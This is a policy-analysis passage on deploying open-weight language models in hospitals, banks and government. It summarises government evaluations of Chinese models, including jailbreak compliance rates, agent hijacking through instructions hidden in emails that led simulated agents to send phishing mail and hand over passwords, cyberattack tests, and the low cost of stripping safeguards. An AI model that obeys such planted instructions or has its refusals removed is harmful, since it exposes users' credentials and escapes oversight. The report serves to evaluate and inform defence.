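These arrangements apply to the manufacturer. A hospital that buys an approved product and fine-tunes it outside the manufacturer's plan has made a different device and can no longer cite the approval as evidence that the device is safe. This mistake is easier to make with an open-weight product, because the hospital's engineers may be able to change the weights without asking anyone.

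### A hospital trial in Freiburg

In *Viability of Open Large Language Models for Clinical Documentation in German Health Care* (2024), Heilmeyer and colleagues at the University Medical Center Freiburg tested whether a hospital could run open models on its own machines for paperwork. They trained four models of about 7 billion parameters to write German medical text, then used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare the results and choose the best one.

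Two human raters then read 102 reports that the chosen model had written from real cases. Both considered 95 of them (93.1%) usable as written or with minor changes. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

This result is encouraging for such a small model, and today's open-weight models should easily beat it. But the trial only tested drafting, so it doesn't show what happens in routine use, when doctors may be tired and have many letters to sign. The other seven reports needed more than minor changes. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 5,000 patients a month would get about 340 such drafts, and would rely on doctors to spot them.

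### What the DeepSeek restrictions cover

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, runs a chatbot on its own servers and also publishes its models' weights. It is often unclear from news reports about a "DeepSeek ban" whether a government has restricted the chatbot or the weights. The legal texts differ a good deal.

| Authority | What it restricts | Does this cover downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | The processing of Italian users' data by the companies behind the chatbot | No |
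| Australia's Department of Home Affairs, February 2025 | DeepSeek products, applications and web services on federal government systems | Unclear, because "products" could include a model file |
| The Czech cybersecurity agency, July 2025 | DeepSeek's products and services, in a formal warning to bodies under the country's cybersecurity law | No, if the model is open to inspection and runs locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers |
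| The US Congress, in the defence authorisation act for 2026 | AI that DeepSeek or its backer High-Flyer developed, on Defense Department systems and in contractors' work for the department | Yes, because the definition depends on who developed the AI |

The Italian and Czech measures respond mainly to the risk that data will reach China. Self-hosting largely removes that risk, as the Czech agency recognises. The American law addresses a different risk, that the developer may have put something harmful in the model, which would still be there on an isolated machine. A defence contractor therefore can't satisfy the American rule by running DeepSeek offline.

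It is still unclear how agencies should treat derivatives. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Most of what the model learned came from DeepSeek, though an Australian agency could argue that it is Perplexity's product. The agency should ask for a ruling before installing it.

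R1 1776 also shows that some refusals have little to do with safety. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. A ministry that deals with Chinese documents has good reason to remove that behaviour, and should test the model in every language the ministry uses.

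### American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published some of the most detailed government tests of open-weight models. The table gives its main findings on four Chinese models, the last of which it tested with the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model and date of results | Capability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|
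| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Behind the best US models | Complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier | None reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was about 6 months older | Refused most malicious cyber questions but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
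| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well below the best US models at cyberattacks, but above GLM-5.2 | Safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, so it works without access to the weights. The 94% figure comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while doing a task. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

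A hospital that lets a model read incoming email should worry more about this than about refusals, because the attacker doesn't need a login.

Less than a year later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. Attacks that an automated system adapted to each model were more effective. GLM-5.2 withstood these for longer than other open-weight models, but for less time than the closed American ones. A rule that treats all Chinese models as equally easy to hijack would therefore be out of date, and organisations need results for the exact model they run.

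The GLM-5.2 assessment is unusually useful to organisations that self-host because CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented, without adding filters. It used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. For the safeguard tests, the American models had their vendors' filters switched on. The tests are therefore a fair comparison between running downloaded weights and using a vendor's service. They are a poor guide to how the models themselves differ, since some of the American advantage may come from filters that a bank could replace with its own.

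GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. On cybersecurity, its refusals depended heavily on how the request sounded. It refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten technical tasks that asked for a working attack on a flaw in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). But the result fits Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 during the company's July breach.

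CAISI did not test any version of the model with its refusals removed. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because people can also alter the weights.

#### Measuring the capability gap

CAISI estimates capability in much the same way that examiners compare students who took different papers. Each model gets an ability score, each task gets a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the chance of success. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by three:

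3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance (12.5 ÷ 13.5).

The average doesn't show how much the gap varies by subject. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78% respectively. A hospital that wants help with medical literature may hardly notice the gap, but a bank modernising old software probably would.

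DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because it used some tests that developers can't have seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. Epoch AI's four-month figure, also from May 2026, measures something slightly different because it compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones.

CAISI has a stake in the results, though. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to study "adversary" systems, and the Commerce Secretary responded to the first DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". That evaluation also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, and CAISI published that too. Its willingness to report results that favour Chinese developers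 is a good reason to take its unfavourable findings seriously.

#### Attacks by Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

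The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. But a small hospital with neglected systems might resemble the simulation.

Chinese models have improved since. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China say that NIST identified a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They also cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. The committees put the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

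The House Homeland Security Committee treats this as a reason to limit dependence on Chinese models, and one heading in its recommendations is "Know What Is Running". These recommendations from lawmakers do not bind banks. A bank's choice of model also does little to protect it. In the report's example, attackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and forbidding those banks to use DeepSeek would not have prevented the attacks.

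Zhipu is on the US Entity List, which mainly restricts exports to the company. The listing doesn't in itself make it illegal to run a model that Zhipu has already published, but a bank should still take legal advice before buying support from Zhipu or sending it technical data.

### The White House review

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which AI companies would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Officials described the programme to companies at a private meeting on 4 August. It would not apply to open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

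Other reports also describe an exemption but mention different models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, is about Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) mentions those made by American companies. The simplest explanation is that both are exempt. The exemption may be temporary, since *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering adding open models later.

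The exclusion is well reported but not officially confirmed. The White House chose not to publish the framework, so nobody outside the meetings can check the reports. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The headline about sparing Chinese models from "US tests" is somewhat misleading. CAISI can test published weights without the developer's permission, and the House report suggests that NIST was still assessing Chinese models after the August meeting. Open-weight models are exempt only from a government check before release. That exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so early testing matters more for them than for closed models. It is easier to defend on practical grounds, because Moonshot would have little reason to volunteer and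 an American developer might resent delays that its Chinese rivals avoid.

For a hospital, the consequence is simple. It can't assume that anyone in government examined an open-weight model before it appeared.

American policy has not settled since then. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and outside audits. A new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that its chairman, Jay Clayton, has warned that people can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes once they are public. His warning doesn't show whether he wants to restrict them.

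Just Security has published a proposal for tests that any model would have to pass to count as trustworthy, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary. According to the proposal, NIST can issue such guidelines but can't make them compulsory, so binding standards would need a different authority. The proposal's claim that no Chinese model would come close to passing is less certain given GLM-5.2's hijacking results.

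Government buyers could still apply the tests through their contracts. NIST says CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI during procurement.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defence ministries particularly object that the vendor of a hosted model can restrict how they use it. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Defense Department called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

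Anthropic, whose Claude models the Defense Department was already using on classified networks, would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had to be able to use the model for every lawful purpose, and that a private company shouldn't decide military policy. At the end of February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Defense Secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

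The two sides were arguing about contract terms, which are separate from whether a model refuses requests. A contract can permit any lawful use and the model can still decline to discuss explosives, as gpt-oss-120b did when EdgeRunner tested it on veterans' questions. A ministry that gets the terms it wants from a vendor may therefore still have a model that refuses its requests.

Open weights would have avoided the department's contract problem, because no vendor could have cut off its access, but licences can still restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Other governments had to wait for Meta to extend the exception to them, even if they had chosen open weights to be independent.

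### Two public programmes

Some governments fund open models so that they depend less on foreign companies. Their approaches to safety are very different.

Switzerland's Apertus came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so an auditor can investigate questions that she can't answer for most open-weight models. The technical report includes standard public tests for bias, toxic language and responses to harmful requests. These tests are a useful starting point, but they can't show how the model would behave in a Swiss hospital.

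Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, the national programme, develops them by further training other developers' models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. It publishes results on a regional benchmark that includes detecting toxic text. In the model cards for several releases, AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned the models for safety and that users should do their own safety training.

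That warning is clear, and a bank in Singapore should take it literally. A government's name on a model doesn't mean the model will refuse harmful requests. The Qwen-based versions are also derived from Chinese models, as are some of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

### Official rules on removing refusals

The medical-device laws contain no specific rule on removing a language model's refusals. If the model is part of a device, removing them changes the device's design, and whoever makes the change has to assess its risks as they would for any other design change. A regulator could plausibly accept the change for a toxicology tool that only specialists use and reject it for a chatbot that talks to patients.

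In its evaluations, CAISI warns that people can remove a model's safeguards but neither approves nor forbids doing so, and the warning does not give a hospital permission. The Defense Department's strategy comes closest to encouraging removal, because a trained refusal can obstruct a lawful mission just as a usage policy can. But the strategy addresses usage policies, and reading it as an instruction to alter a model's weights would go too far. AI Singapore instead advises users to add safety training.

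These documents don't prove that no ministry has a rule, especially since armed forces keep many of their rules secret. A hospital or contractor that plans to remove refusals should ask its own regulator or contracting officer in writing whether any rule applies. Even a vague official answer would be far more useful in a later dispute than the absence of a published rule.

### National control and outside checks

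The strongest argument for sovereign deployment is continuity, which UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also lists as a benefit of open weights. The US government's suspension of foreigners' access to Fable 5 gives European health ministries good reason to want continuity.

A ministry that runs its own model no longer has a vendor that might interfere, but it also loses an outsider that might object. Anthropic's refusal became public because the department needed something from the company. If the department had run an open-weight model with its refusals removed, no supplier could have refused, and the public might never have learned what the model was for.

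Relying on vendors to supervise a ministry would be a mistake. Anthropic is not elected, and a company with worse judgement could use the same power to block a legitimate operation or protect its other business. Courts, parliaments and public auditors have a much better claim to supervise a ministry, but they work slowly and often learn of a programme only after it has begun. An auditor without a security clearance may never learn of it.

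The case for national control is stronger when oversight bodies can inspect the system. A benefits agency that self-hosts a model can give the national auditor the weights, the test results and a sample of decisions, which is more than most vendors would provide. An intelligence service can do the same only if someone outside it has the clearance, technical skill and authority to inspect the model. If nobody does, the service should arrange outside inspection before it removes the model's refusals, because it will have little reason to do so afterwards.
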